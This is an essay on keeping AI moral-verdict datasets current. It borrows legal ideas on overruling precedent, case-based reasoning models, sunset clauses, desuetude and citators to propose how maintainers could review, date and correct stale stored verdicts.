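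*Atkins* remains in force, but courts still disagree about whom it protects. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's attempt to execute a man whom lower courts had found intellectually disabled (Duggins, 2026, *SCOTUS rules against Alabama's plans to execute intellectually disabled inmate*). A month later it declined to hear the case of a Texas prisoner whom both defense and state experts considered ineligible for execution (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*).

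### A trend that reversed

The death penalty is also a well-known example of why it is risky to infer morality from trends. When the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), no state had executed anyone since 1967. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote a separate opinion. Three objected mainly to how arbitrarily states imposed the penalty. The other two, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, considered it unconstitutional in itself, partly because they believed society had rejected it or would if it knew the facts.

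At least 35 states then passed new death penalty laws. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court upheld Georgia's law, and the lead opinion cited the new laws as strong evidence that Americans still accepted the death penalty. Marshall conceded in dissent that the laws mattered but maintained that an informed public would not accept it. That claim is hard to test with legislation or ordinary polls, because they reflect what people think with the information they have.

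Justice Sandra Day O'Connor returned to the episode in *Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988). She wrote that judges in 1972 could have mistaken the decline in executions for a national consensus against the death penalty. If the Court had banned the death penalty on that basis, the mistake would have been very hard to correct, because legislatures would probably have been unable to bring it back. A court that follows a trend may also prevent the evidence that would show the trend has reversed.

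A Supreme Court ruling does not always stop states from passing laws that conflict with it. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court barred the death penalty for raping a child when the victim survives, after finding that only six states allowed that penalty. Florida passed a law allowing it anyway in 2023. Rogers (2026) predicts in the opinion piece *Child rape, the death penalty, and a ruling five states want overturned* that a Florida case will lead the Court to overturn the ruling.

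An AI system's maintainers are in a better position than the Court in this respect. After they change a stored verdict, raters can still disagree with the new one, so maintainers can find out whether opinion has moved back as long as they keep the case among their anchor cases.

### The European Court's living instrument

The European Court of Human Rights treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions. It introduced the phrase in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), after a court on the Isle of Man sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch. The island's attorney general argued that birching did not outrage local opinion. The judges looked instead to standards across the member states, and they suspected that the islanders valued birching as a deterrent because it was degrading. The lone dissenter,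 Gerald Fitzmaurice, admitted that growing up with corporal punishment at school might have influenced his view.

The Court took longer to change course on transgender rights. It held three times that the United Kingdom did not have to recognize a transgender person's new gender in law. The votes on the right to private life were 12–3 in 1986, 10–8 in 1990 and 11–9 in 1998, and the judges repeatedly told the government to keep the matter under review. They unanimously ruled the other way in *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin, a transgender woman, had to pay social insurance contributions until 65, the pension age for men, while other women stopped at 60.

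The judges said that their past decisions did not formally bind them, but that for the sake of certainty and equality they would not depart from one without good reason. They added that a court that never adapted could become an obstacle to reform.

The judges had less evidence of change than their unanimous vote might suggest. Liberty, a British civil rights group, had found in 1998 that only four of the 37 countries it studied, one of them the United Kingdom, did not allow a change to the birth certificate. Its update for *Goodwin* found no increase in full legal recognition within Europe since then, but it did find further developments in countries such as Canada and South Africa. The judges gave more weight to the international trend than to the lack of a common European approach. They also found it illogical that the state health service paid for surgery whose result the law would not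 recognize.

So the evidence changed less between 1998 and 2002 than the weight the judges gave it. But the judgment is clearer than *Lawrence* about what had happened to the precedents. In the terms used for datasets, the judges treated the old decisions as stale. They held that the issue no longer fell within the government's discretion, without declaring that the earlier judgments had been wrong from the start.

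### Applying the factors to a stored verdict

The factors from *Dobbs* were made for legal opinions, and they carry over unevenly to moral verdicts.

The nature of the error, which courts consider when deciding whether to overrule a precedent, is also useful for deciding which verdicts in a dataset to check first. Suppose a system consults one verdict 10,000 times a year, with a 5% chance that it is stale, and another 200 times a year, with a 60% chance. The expected number of wrong answers is 500 a year for the first and 120 for the second. But if the second verdict concerns whether to report abuse, and each wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the second should be checked first. Weighting errors by harm requires a moral judgment that the ratings do not contain.

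Maintainers usually cannot assess the quality of the reasoning behind a verdict. The *Dobbs* majority could go through *Roe* argument by argument, but most stored verdicts have no recorded reasons. A language model could write a plausible justification for a label, but it would only be a guess at the rater's reasons. Maintainers can at least check how many people rated the case, how far they agreed and whether the description was clear. A case repository could also store explanations with each verdict, like those that Feng and colleagues' legal experts gave.

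Workability is easier to measure for a stored verdict than for a precedent. Maintainers could give new situations to pairs of raters, with and without the stored case as a guide. If agreement rose from 60% without the case to 75% with it, the case would be providing guidance. If agreement rose only to 61%, the case would be providing almost none, and a clearer description might be more useful than a new verdict. The same test would work with pairs of AI models, although shared mistakes would inflate their agreement.

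Just as a precedent can affect other areas of law, a verdict in a dataset can affect how related cases are judged. A verdict that conflicts with more recent ones on similar situations is a good candidate for rechecking. The 1935 decision in *Slaughter* had become isolated among later cases in a similar way. But the conflict doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and overruling one case can change what the others imply.

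Reliance is a much weaker reason to keep a precedent in AI than in law. Few people plan their lives around an AI system's opinion of uninviting a wedding guest. They rely on the norm, because they want to know how the guest and other people will react, and an outdated verdict misleads them. The *Casey* majority recognized a broader kind of reliance, on expectations around which people had organized their lives, but the *Dobbs* majority rejected it as too hard for judges to assess. Even with this broader kind, people would be relying on the norm and not on the AI system's record of it.

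Some people rely on a dataset's verdicts staying the same. A company may have tested a product assuming that the underlying model will keep treating certain requests as acceptable. Users of a forum with an AI moderator learn what it permits. Researchers who compare this year's models with last year's need the same answer key for both. All of them could adapt if they had notice and access to the old version, so their reliance justifies managing a change carefully, but not keeping an outdated verdict in use.

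The *Dobbs* majority wrote that judges must not follow public opinion, because their task is to interpret the law. That objection hardly applies to a norm dataset meant to record public opinion, but it applies more to a case repository meant to guide an AI system's conduct, if its makers also want the system to respect people's rights when a majority does not. They would have to record which verdicts depend on public opinion so that later maintainers know what evidence could justify changing a verdict.

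Maintainers therefore have less reason than courts to keep a verdict that people no longer hold. In most cases only the maintainers can correct it, and the Supreme Court gives the same reason for overruling constitutional decisions more readily than others. Equal treatment still requires that two people who ask the same question in the same week get the same verdict. Noise in new ratings is also a good reason for caution, but better measurement can reduce that noise.

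### Prospective overruling

When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to past events too. This is because the case itself concerns past events, and because judges by tradition declare what the law is instead of making new law. In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for attempting to rape his wife, even though legal authorities had held for centuries that a husband could not commit that crime. Lord Keith wrote that the status of married women had changed beyond recognition. The husband complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had been convicted of something that was not a crime when he did it. The Court rejected the complaint in 1995, partly because earlier cases had made the change foreseeable.

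Prospective overruling limits a new rule to future events, which protects people who relied on the old one. In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil* (1932), the US Supreme Court allowed state courts to do this. The railway had persuaded Montana's highest court that a precedent was wrong, but the court changed the rule only for the future and made the railway pay under the old one. A party that expects this result has little reason to challenge a precedent.

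Abandoning a precedent also raises a problem of equal treatment. From 1965 the US Supreme Court sometimes withheld new rights from defendants whose cases had begun earlier. In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), however, it held that a new constitutional rule for criminal trials must apply to every case still on direct appeal. The UK House of Lords accepted in 2005 that it could overrule prospectively in exceptional cases, but declined to do so in the case before it.

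The nearest equivalent in AI is to give a new verdict a starting date and keep the old one for events before it. A system that gives advice should use the current norm, but one that judges past conduct should normally use the norm that applied at the time. For example, an AI tool that reviews workplace complaints should not apply an April 2020 verdict against handshakes to someone who offered a colleague a handshake that January.

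This is straightforward in a case repository, because a system can retrieve verdicts by date. A model's weights have no dates attached to individual verdicts, so a developer can only approximate it by putting the change into a new model and keeping the old one available for a while, so that companies can switch when they are ready. Anyone still using the old model would keep getting its outdated verdicts.

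When a label was never accurate, maintainers should correct it for past dates as well as future ones, rescore any tests that used it, and reopen any decisions in which the system judged people by it.

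## What overruling one case does to the rest of a case base

After maintainers overrule an outdated verdict, a system may still reach that verdict in the same situation because other stored cases support it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked out when this happens with legal precedents. Much of their work uses the reason model of precedent, which the philosopher John Horty developed from earlier work by Grant Lamond.

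### The reason model

The model describes a case base, which is a collection of decided cases. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains that each case consists of:

- the relevant facts, called factors, each of which favors one side or the other
- the outcome
- the reason, meaning the factor or factors on the winning side that the court relied on

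A decision shows that the court gave its reason more weight than all the losing-side factors present in the case combined. Formally, if U is any set of those factors and V is any set of winning-side factors that includes the whole reason, the decision ranks V above U, written U < V.

A court may decide a new case for one side only if it can give a reason that doesn't reverse a ranking already in the case base. If only one outcome passes this test, the court must choose it. The rankings come entirely from past decisions, so nobody has to give each factor a numerical weight.

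For an example outside the law, suppose a case repository contains precedent A, on whether it is acceptable to send a condolence letter drafted by a chatbot. (The cases here are invented.) The sender had heavily edited the draft (factor e), which favors "acceptable", but had also passed the letter off as their own words (factor o), which favors "wrong". Raters judged the act wrong because of o, so A gives the ranking {e} < {o}.

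Now another sender does the same thing. The only factor in the sender's favor is e, and judging the letter acceptable because of e would rank e above o. That would contradict A, so the system must judge the letter wrong.

A third sender also edits the draft heavily and sends it as their own words, but later tells the family about the chatbot. This disclosure, d, is a second factor in favor of "acceptable". Since d was absent from A, A does not settle whether e and d together outrank o. The system can therefore distinguish A by judging the new letter acceptable because of e and d, and A stays in force.

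The reason the system gives affects later cases. If it gave d alone as its reason, it would also have to accept a letter that the sender disclosed but never edited, provided o was the only factor against it. A reason that includes more factors applies to fewer later cases.

### Why deleting one precedent may change nothing

Suppose opinion changes and new raters find it acceptable to pass off a heavily edited letter as one's own. The maintainers then delete A, which removes every ranking that came from it.

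However, the repository also contains case C, about another heavily edited letter that the sender passed off as their own. This one included a memory of the dead person that the chatbot had made up (factor m). Raters judged the letter wrong, and the recorded reason was o alone. C therefore also ranks o above e, so even after A is deleted, the system must still judge a letter with only e and o to be wrong.

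To avoid this, maintainers need to find every case that blocks the new verdict. Canavotto calls these cases defeaters in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. A defeater is a case with the opposite outcome whose reason is present in the new situation and whose facts include the reason for the new verdict. Here, the defeaters are all the cases that raters judged wrong because of o alone, even though e was present. Some might concern thank-you notes or wedding speeches, if the repository describes those with the same factors.

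The verdict in C may still be accurate, since people could keep objecting to invented memories long after they stop objecting to chatbots. Mullins describes a milder remedy than deletion, which is to replace a case's reason with a larger set of factors from the same case. If the reason for C becomes o and m together, the letter is still wrong, but C no longer implies that o alone ranks above e. A can't be changed this way because its reason already includes every factor against the letter.

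Courts sometimes narrow precedents in this way. Under an old English doctrine, employers were not liable when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier decisions as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins classes this as a constrained form of overruling because it removes rankings, whereas distinguishing only adds them. Maintainers who want to narrow C should first ask new raters why they object to the letter. Otherwise, they would attribute to the old raters a reason they never gave.

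Deleting A and narrowing C only reopens the question. To settle it, the maintainers have to add a new case, B, in which a letter with e and o is acceptable because of e. The table shows which verdicts the model requires at each stage. "Open" means the model allows either verdict.

| Letter | A and C in force | A deleted | A deleted, C narrowed, B added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, passed off | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
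| Edited, passed off, later disclosed | Open | Open | Acceptable |
| Edited, passed off, invented memory | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unedited, passed off, later disclosed | Open | Open | Open |

The second row changes even though nobody has rated that letter again, because if editing alone is enough to excuse the sender, editing and disclosure together must be enough too.

### Verdicts without reasons

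Most stored verdicts have no recorded reason, so maintainers of a norm dataset could not apply the model as it stands. A simpler version, the result model, uses only facts and outcomes. Under this version, a precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome, meaning that the new case has all the factors that favored that outcome and no additional factors against it.

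Under the result model, C never settled the question about an ordinary edited letter, because that letter has no invented memory. Deleting A would therefore be enough, unless the case base contained an even stricter verdict. For example, if raters had condemned an edited letter from someone too upset to write without help, that verdict would still rule out an edited letter from someone without this excuse.

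Reasons let each case guide more decisions, but they require more corrections when one verdict changes. Mullins shows that the two models impose the same requirements if every reason in the case base is as narrow as the facts of its case allow.

Neither model fits a crowd of raters perfectly. A court usually tries to be consistent with earlier decisions and gives an official reason, while 50 raters may have different reasons and no duty to agree with last year's raters. Two verdicts that contradict each other in the model might both be accurate records of what people think. Maintainers can use the rankings to find cases that need new ratings, but a contradiction alone doesn't justify changing a label.

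### Keeping the old and new verdicts together

Maintainers might add B and leave A in place, by mistake or to keep the record complete. The case base then contains both {e} < {o} and {o} < {e}. The ordinary reason model can't handle this because it requires a consistent case base. If each new decision by a court had to make the case base consistent again, no decision would be allowed.

Canavotto examines a weaker rule that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add new contradictions to the case base. With both A and B in the case base, a letter with e and o can be judged either acceptable or wrong, since the case base already contradicts itself on that point. But a letter with e, o and d must be judged acceptable. B implies that e and d together outrank o, and A can't imply the opposite because it didn't involve disclosure, so judging this letter wrong would create a new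 contradiction.

Canavotto proves that this rule never requires opposite verdicts on the same case. The rule is also practical to apply. Ten factors on each side give 2²⁰, or about a million, pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but Canavotto's shortcut needs at most 3,000 comparisons if there are 1,000 past cases for each side.

An inconsistent case base can therefore still provide guidance, but it provides the least on the question that the maintainers wanted to correct. Two people who ask that question in the same week could get opposite answers.

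### How computational models treat changing case law

Early programs for reasoning with legal cases ignored dates. *Accommodating Change*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports that the best-known ones gave all their cases equal status, although the cases in one of them, CATO, went back to 1945. In the 1990s, Don Berman and Carole Hafner argued that this distorted the role of precedents. They identified "red flags", signs that a stable area of law is starting to change and that courts may soon refine or overturn its precedents. They also proposed recording the purposes behind the law, so that a program could explain a change in doctrine by a change in what society wanted the law to achieve.

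Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change, and each could happen to the condolence letter:

- **Broadening.** "Passing off" comes to include letters in which a chatbot only corrected the style.
- **Narrowing.** It comes to apply only when a chatbot wrote nearly everything.
- **Priority.** Editing comes to outweigh passing off.
- **Effect.** Disclosure switches sides, because grieving families come to find it tactless.

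Deleting a factor from the model is more drastic, since it also removes everything that mattered only because of that factor. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues regard this as a last resort and point out that lowering the factor's priority often has a similar effect. Factor o, for example, should stay in the repository even after e outranks it, because it may still decide cases in which the sender edited nothing. Keeping it also makes the change easier to reverse, which is useful because some preferences swing back and forth.

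*Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) models change as a cycle. It builds on the work of the legal scholar Edward Levi, who in 1948 described law as a "moving classification system", in which courts rework the rules as they apply them. First, courts create a rule and refine it until it has a clear boundary. Then they add exceptions and distinguish awkward cases. Eventually the rule has too many exceptions to be useful, and a court replaces it with a new one that covers as many of the old cases as possible.

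One of Levi's examples concerns liability for injuries to third parties. Courts first held people liable for things that were dangerous in themselves, such as guns, but not for things that were dangerous only because of a defect. The buyer of a faulty car that overturned therefore lost in *Cadillac v Johnson*. The facts of *McPherson v Buick* were very similar, but the court extended liability to things that are dangerous when negligently made, and the buyer won. *Cadillac* then stopped working as a precedent because its outcome no longer fitted the rule.

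In this model, one decision can change the standing of many others. Henderson and Bench-Capon outline a program that would take a proposed new rule, list the old cases it would classify differently, and let a person decide whether to adopt it. The program would not predict whether the law should change, because that depends on social attitudes outside the cases. A similar list would help the maintainers of a case repository, who could have new raters check the affected cases before adopting a new rule.

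A rule can also change without a new decision if it depends on an outside definition. In the researchers' invented example, a welfare benefit goes to anyone who is a minor. When the UK lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, a rule like this would have immediately stopped covering 19-year-olds. A stored verdict about giving alcohol to "someone under the legal drinking age" would likewise change if that age changed. This saves work only if the definition moves in the same direction as opinion.

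### Adding dates and courts

Several recent models add dates and the rank of courts. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) treat a classifier that predicts legal outcomes as a system that reasons from past cases, so that they can check whether its predictions respect precedent. Their main example is a new case before the High Court of England and Wales, with six relevant earlier decisions, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant.

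The model first discards two decisions by county courts, which can't bind the High Court. It then discards a Supreme Court decision that a later Supreme Court ruling contradicted and so overruled. The three remaining decisions still conflict, so the model applies the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails, regardless of how many decisions are on each side.

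An earlier version, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), also discards decisions that a court made without knowing about a binding precedent from a higher court. These models are theoretical, and the 2025 paper presents its logic as a basis for future checking tools.

A norm dataset has no courts, but its maintainers could rank verdicts by the strength of the evidence. A new verdict from 143 raters would override any number of older verdicts from one rater each. One new rating would not override an older verdict from 50 raters just because it is newer.

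*Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) adds the intermediate steps of a decision. For the condolence letter, o might support the conclusion that the letter misleads the family, which might in turn support the verdict that sending it is wrong. If most people come to assume that letters are written with a chatbot's help, o no longer shows that anyone was misled. Every case that relied on this step, including cases about speeches and thank-you notes, would then need new ratings, but cases in which the letter was misleading for some other reason would not.

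### Retrieval by similarity

Many case-based systems retrieve the past cases whose descriptions most resemble the new one, rather than comparing factors. In a simple version, the system takes the five most similar cases and follows the majority.

Suppose the repository has A and six similar cases about edited letters, all with the verdict "wrong", and the maintainers change A to "acceptable". When someone asks about a letter just like the one in A, the system retrieves A and four of the unchanged cases, and the answer is "wrong" by four votes to one. Weighting the votes by similarity barely helps. If A has a similarity score of 0.95 and the others have 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85, "wrong" still wins by 3.50 to 0.95.

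Deleting A would be even less useful, because another stale case would take its place and all five votes would go to the old verdict. The new verdict wins only when at least three of the five retrieved cases have it. This could be a serious problem in the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains many reworked forms of each original judgment.

A correction can also spread too far when cases are similar. A letter with an invented memory may read almost like one without it. If the maintainers corrected enough cases about ordinary edited letters, the system could start to approve of invented memories too.

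A better system would use similarity only to find candidate cases, then compare their factors, dates and evidence. Today's language models could do much of this comparison if the entries contained the necessary information, including whether each case is still in force.

### Verdicts in a model's weights

Henderson and Bench-Capon argue that training a classifier on past cases amounts to denying that law changes, because the method relies on patterns in old decisions holding for new ones. Deleting a verdict from the training data does not change a model already trained on it. Developers could retrain the model without A, but C and many similar cases would remain, and the new model would probably learn the same attitude from them.

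Developers can instead train the existing model further on corrected examples, or use model editing, which changes selected weights directly so that the model answers a particular question differently. Both methods can do too little or too much. The model might accept the letter in A but condemn the same letter when the case is worded differently, or it might start to accept every letter that a chatbot had a part in. Developers can use the table of condolence letters to test for both problems. After the correction, the model should accept the first two letters and still condemn the one with the invented memory.

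When Jiang and colleagues corrected Delphi, its failures on human rights statements fell by about half. The corrections seem to have carried over only partly to related questions, and only after a very large number of examples. The result can't show what correcting a single verdict would do.

A successful edit could also fail when the same conflict is told from another point of view, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that this changes many model verdicts. An edited model might classify the condolence letter as acceptable when the sender describes it but still as wrong when the family does. Developers would have to test the edit on both versions, several times each.

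## Expiry dates, review dates and version histories

A court can overrule an outdated precedent only if someone brings a case about it, so an old rule can survive long after its purpose is gone. Until 1827, people taking certain degrees at Oxford had to swear never to be reconciled with Henry Symeonis, a 13th-century townsman whose offense the university had long forgotten. Legal systems have several ways to prompt a review of old rules, or at least to mark which are still in force, and the maintainers of a case repository could adapt these methods.

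### Sunset clauses

A sunset is a preset date on which a rule or verdict lapses unless someone renews it. In the foreword to a report on sunset clauses by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), Philip Norton argues that a renewable clause should also state how the legislature will review whether the law has worked.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows what can happen when an expiry date arrives. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and later extended it. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports that a five-year and an 18-month renewal both failed in April 2026. Congress then passed two short extensions, the second described in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch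 of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), and the law lapsed on June 12.

Surveillance continued after that day because existing court orders stay valid until they expire. Agencies will then generally need a separate order for each target under an older part of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) says collection under the existing orders will end on March 17, 2027. In November, Congress was still arguing about renewal.

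A case repository would need similar rules for what happens after a verdict lapses. People will still ask the AI system the same question, and without a stored verdict the system will rely on attitudes it learned in training, which may be even older than the lapsed verdict.

Automatic expiry would also remove far more accurate verdicts than stale ones. By the rough estimate from repeated ratings, 20 to 40 of every 1,000 simple labels are stale after ten years. If all 1,000 lapsed then and nobody renewed them, the repository would lose at least 960 accurate verdicts. Expiry suits verdicts that depend on temporary circumstances, such as the spring 2020 verdict against handshakes. Most others would be better marked as overdue for review and kept in use.

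### Is the review real?

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel expired, contrary to the common criticism that legislators renew everything out of habit. Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth. But expiry doesn't prove that anyone evaluated the laws, and the study found a large gap between the theory of sunsets as policy experiments and how legislators used them.

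According to MacIsaac's *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes* (1983), 44 US states had some kind of sunset law by the early 1980s. Florida scheduled more than 3,000 provisions to expire between 1982 and 1991 and required legislative subcommittees to start reviewing them 15 months ahead. The most dramatic early result was trucking deregulation. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits Texas's sunset reviews with saving $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on them. Savings are easier to count than outdated rules, but a review can save money without removing any such rules.

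The largest claim comes from Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's study of about 60 years of state data. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's paper for the Archbridge Institute, reports that economic output per person was about 27% higher within ten years of a state adopting sunset provisions. That effect is implausibly large for a review procedure, and it shrank considerably when the researchers left out poorly matched states. The finding that gains tapered off after about five years is more useful for a repository. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value programs, and agencies then learned how to survive later ones.

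Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, surveyed international experience and concluded that expiry and review clauses had so far done little to reduce regulation. One reason is that the influential groups that supported a rule are often still there when it comes up for renewal.

A repository's maintainers could start renewing verdicts by default, even though few people lobby for a verdict about something like wedding invitations. This would do more harm than missing the deadline, because a recent renewal date makes an old verdict look freshly checked. The record should therefore show whether a renewal is based on new ratings. Maintainers should also expect the first full review of an old dataset to find more outdated verdicts than later reviews do, so they shouldn't take a drop in the number as a sign that reviewers have become careless.

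### The 25 years in *Grutter*

Courts rarely put expiry dates on their decisions. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), however, the US Supreme Court let the University of Michigan's law school consider applicants' race, and Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that the Court expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years.

The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, five years before the 25 years mentioned in *Grutter* were up. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that after 20 years no end to the practice was in sight. Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated the 25 years as a limit and noted that the ruling would first affect the college class of 2028. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the number was arbitrary and matched the time between the Court's first approval of such programs and *Grutter*. She read *Grutter* as requiring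 universities to check periodically whether they still needed the programs, not as setting an expiry date.

The justices could disagree about this because the 2003 opinion never specified what would happen after 25 years or how to determine that preferences had become unnecessary. A case record with a date needs to include both what happens on that date and how to decide whether the verdict still holds. For example, "Review in March 2028, and replace the verdict if most new raters reject it" is much harder to misread than "expected to hold until 2028".

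### Laws that lapse through disuse

Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law can lapse through long and open disuse, even if it has no expiry date. The idea goes back to Roman law, and a modern court in West Virginia has applied it.

In *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz* (1992), the manager of an oil company had embezzled $395,515, and the owner's son, a lawyer, offered not to report the crime if the manager paid the money back. A 1923 statute prohibited such deals, and the state bar wanted to reprimand the lawyer. The court, in an opinion by Neely, dismissed the charges and held that the statute was void as applied to victims who only want their money back. The last reported prosecution under the statute dated from 1938.

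Neely set three conditions for a criminal law to lapse:

1. It prohibits only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them, and not acts that are wrong in themselves.
2. People have violated it openly and widely for a long time.
3. The authorities have conspicuously chosen not to enforce it.

No fixed number of years of disuse is enough to void a law, and the legislature can revive a voided law by passing it again. The first condition keeps disuse from legalizing serious crimes. Neely's example is a law against ax murder, which would remain valid even if nobody had been prosecuted under it since Lizzie Borden's trial.

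That condition also requires a current moral judgment, which limits how much disuse can prove, and the same limit applies to stored verdicts. If users constantly ignore a system's advice against some behavior and nobody around them objects, the verdict is worth rechecking. But people often do things they consider wrong, such as speeding or telling convenient lies, so only new ratings can show whether their judgment has changed.

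Unused rules can still do harm. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, calls the traditional doctrine restrictive and proposes a new two-step test. The concern, according to a summary in Criminal Legal News, is that old offenses left on the books allow arbitrary prosecutions. An outdated verdict that no system has retrieved for years could likewise surface when someone asks an unusual question.

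### Calabresi's second look

Guido Calabresi, then a professor at Yale Law School, proposed a broader remedy in the 1982 book *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*. Calabresi argued that legislatures rarely repeal outdated laws because no organized group cares enough to make them. Courts should therefore ask whether an old statute still fits the surrounding law and whether a current majority would support it. If the answer to both is no, a court could strike the statute down, perhaps after a warning. The legislature could then pass the same law again, which it normally can't do when a court finds a law unconstitutional.

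Calabresi rejected two simpler alternatives: desuetude, because it does not cover outdated laws that officials still enforce, and fixed expiry dates, because they are too mechanical. Jack Davies had proposed letting courts revise any statute more than 20 years old. According to *Calabresian Sunset* (Hutchinson and Morgan, 1982), Calabresi replied that a fixed period would apply to some laws that should survive and to others far too late.

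Critics thought the proposal gave courts a legislature's job. MacIsaac cites Abner Mikva's charge that it confused the constitutional roles of Congress and the judiciary, and adds that judges can keep many vaguely worded statutes current by interpreting them. Neely, the judge in *Printz*, raised a practical objection ten years before that case in a mostly favorable review, *Obsolete Statutes, Structural Due Process, and the Power of Courts* (1982). Neely argued that the inertia that kept the old statute in place would also stop the legislature from replacing it, so judge-made rules could fill the gap for a long time.

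This objection is weaker for a case repository, because maintainers with enough money can collect new ratings within weeks, while a legislature may take decades to return to a subject. Maintainers could suspend a verdict that conflicts with newer ones on similar cases and ask raters to judge the case again, though the raters might well confirm the verdict. Used alongside scheduled reviews, the proposal could catch a verdict that goes out of date before its review is due.

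### How fast precedents fall out of use

Maintainers still need a calendar, and one place to look for suitable intervals is research on how quickly precedents age. In the 1970s, William Landes and Richard Posner suggested treating precedents as a capital stock, like a country's machines or roads. The stock provides information about the law, loses value as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee, and grows when judges decide new cases. If Kₜ is the stock in year t, δ the share of its value lost each year, and Iₜ the value of new precedents, then

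Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Kₜ + Iₜ

Researchers estimate δ from citations. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found that the Court cites one of its decisions about 81% less in the decision's twentieth year than in its first, and federal appeals courts cite it about 85% less. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the study covered 6,299 decisions, and the decline was steepest in the early years. Almost none of the characteristics the researchers tested affected the rate, and those that did had very small effects.

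In *Things Fall Apart*, Chang and Miller found a steadier pattern in state supreme courts, with citations falling by a roughly constant ratio each year. This means that precedents have a half-life, the time in which citations fall by half. For the Supreme Court, a fall of 81% over 19 years is about 8.4% a year, or a half-life of about eight years, if we ignore the faster decline at the start.

### From a half-life to a review date

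The same arithmetic can set review dates for verdicts. Let H be the time after which half of a group of verdicts would be stale. If they go stale at a constant rate, the share still accurate after t years is 2^(−t/H). Maintainers who want to review the group before more than a share q is stale should do so after

t = H × log₂(1 / (1 − q))

years. The table sets q at 5%. The middle two rows use the estimates from repeated ratings, and the figure for contested subjects is invented.

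| Basis for the half-life | Half-life | Review after |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court citations, down 81% in 19 years | 8 years | 7 months |
| Five-step labels, 12% stale after ten years | 54 years | 4 years |
| Acceptable-or-unacceptable labels, 3% stale after ten years | 228 years | 17 years |
| Contested subjects, 30% stale after ten years | 19 years | 17 months |

The 228-year half-life is only another way of expressing a loss of 0.3% a year. Nobody can know how verdicts will hold up over that long. Labels could become outdated twice as fast as estimated, which would roughly halve the intervals.

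The first row shows what would happen if maintainers confused use with accuracy. They would recheck everything every seven months and usually find that nothing had changed. Courts stop citing decisions for many reasons other than error. A newer case may state the same rule more clearly, or the question may be so well settled that nobody goes to court over it. Similarly, a repository's verdict against poisoning a neighbor's dog might go unused for ten years because hardly anyone asks about it.

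Use and potential harm should still affect the interval, just as they affect which verdicts to check first. Suppose a review costs c, the verdict has a chance λ of going stale each year, and a year of wrong answers would cost w. With reviews every T years, the average yearly cost is about c/T + λwT/2, because a verdict that goes stale does so halfway between two reviews on average. The cost is lowest when

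T = √(2c / λw)

If a review costs $100, λ is 0.3% and each wrong answer does 10 cents of harm, the best review interval is about eight years for a verdict used 10,000 times a year and 82 years for one used 100 times a year. But if those 100 uses concern whether to report abuse, and each wrong answer does $1,000 of harm, the best interval is about ten months. The dollar values are assumptions.

### Citators, Restatements and dated laws

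Users need to know when maintainers have changed a verdict. Lawyers check whether a precedent is still good law by using a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and flags those that overruled or criticized it. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* lists three for American law: Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite.

Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree about whether a later case treats an earlier one negatively. Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the services had flagged negative treatment. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%, according to beSpacific's *Is it a "Good" Case?*. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Agreement across all citations would be much higher, since the sample leaves out those that every service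 considered harmless, but lawyers are looking for negative treatment. One labeling error can also lead to errors about other cases, as Niedringhaus (2019) reports in a review of the study.

If professional legal editors disagree this often, a repository's maintainers probably will too unless each status has a clear definition. "Superseded" could mean that a drift test found a change and a new verdict exists, while "withdrawn" could mean that the old label was never accurate. Two maintainers could separately label the same sample of cases to check that they apply the terms consistently.

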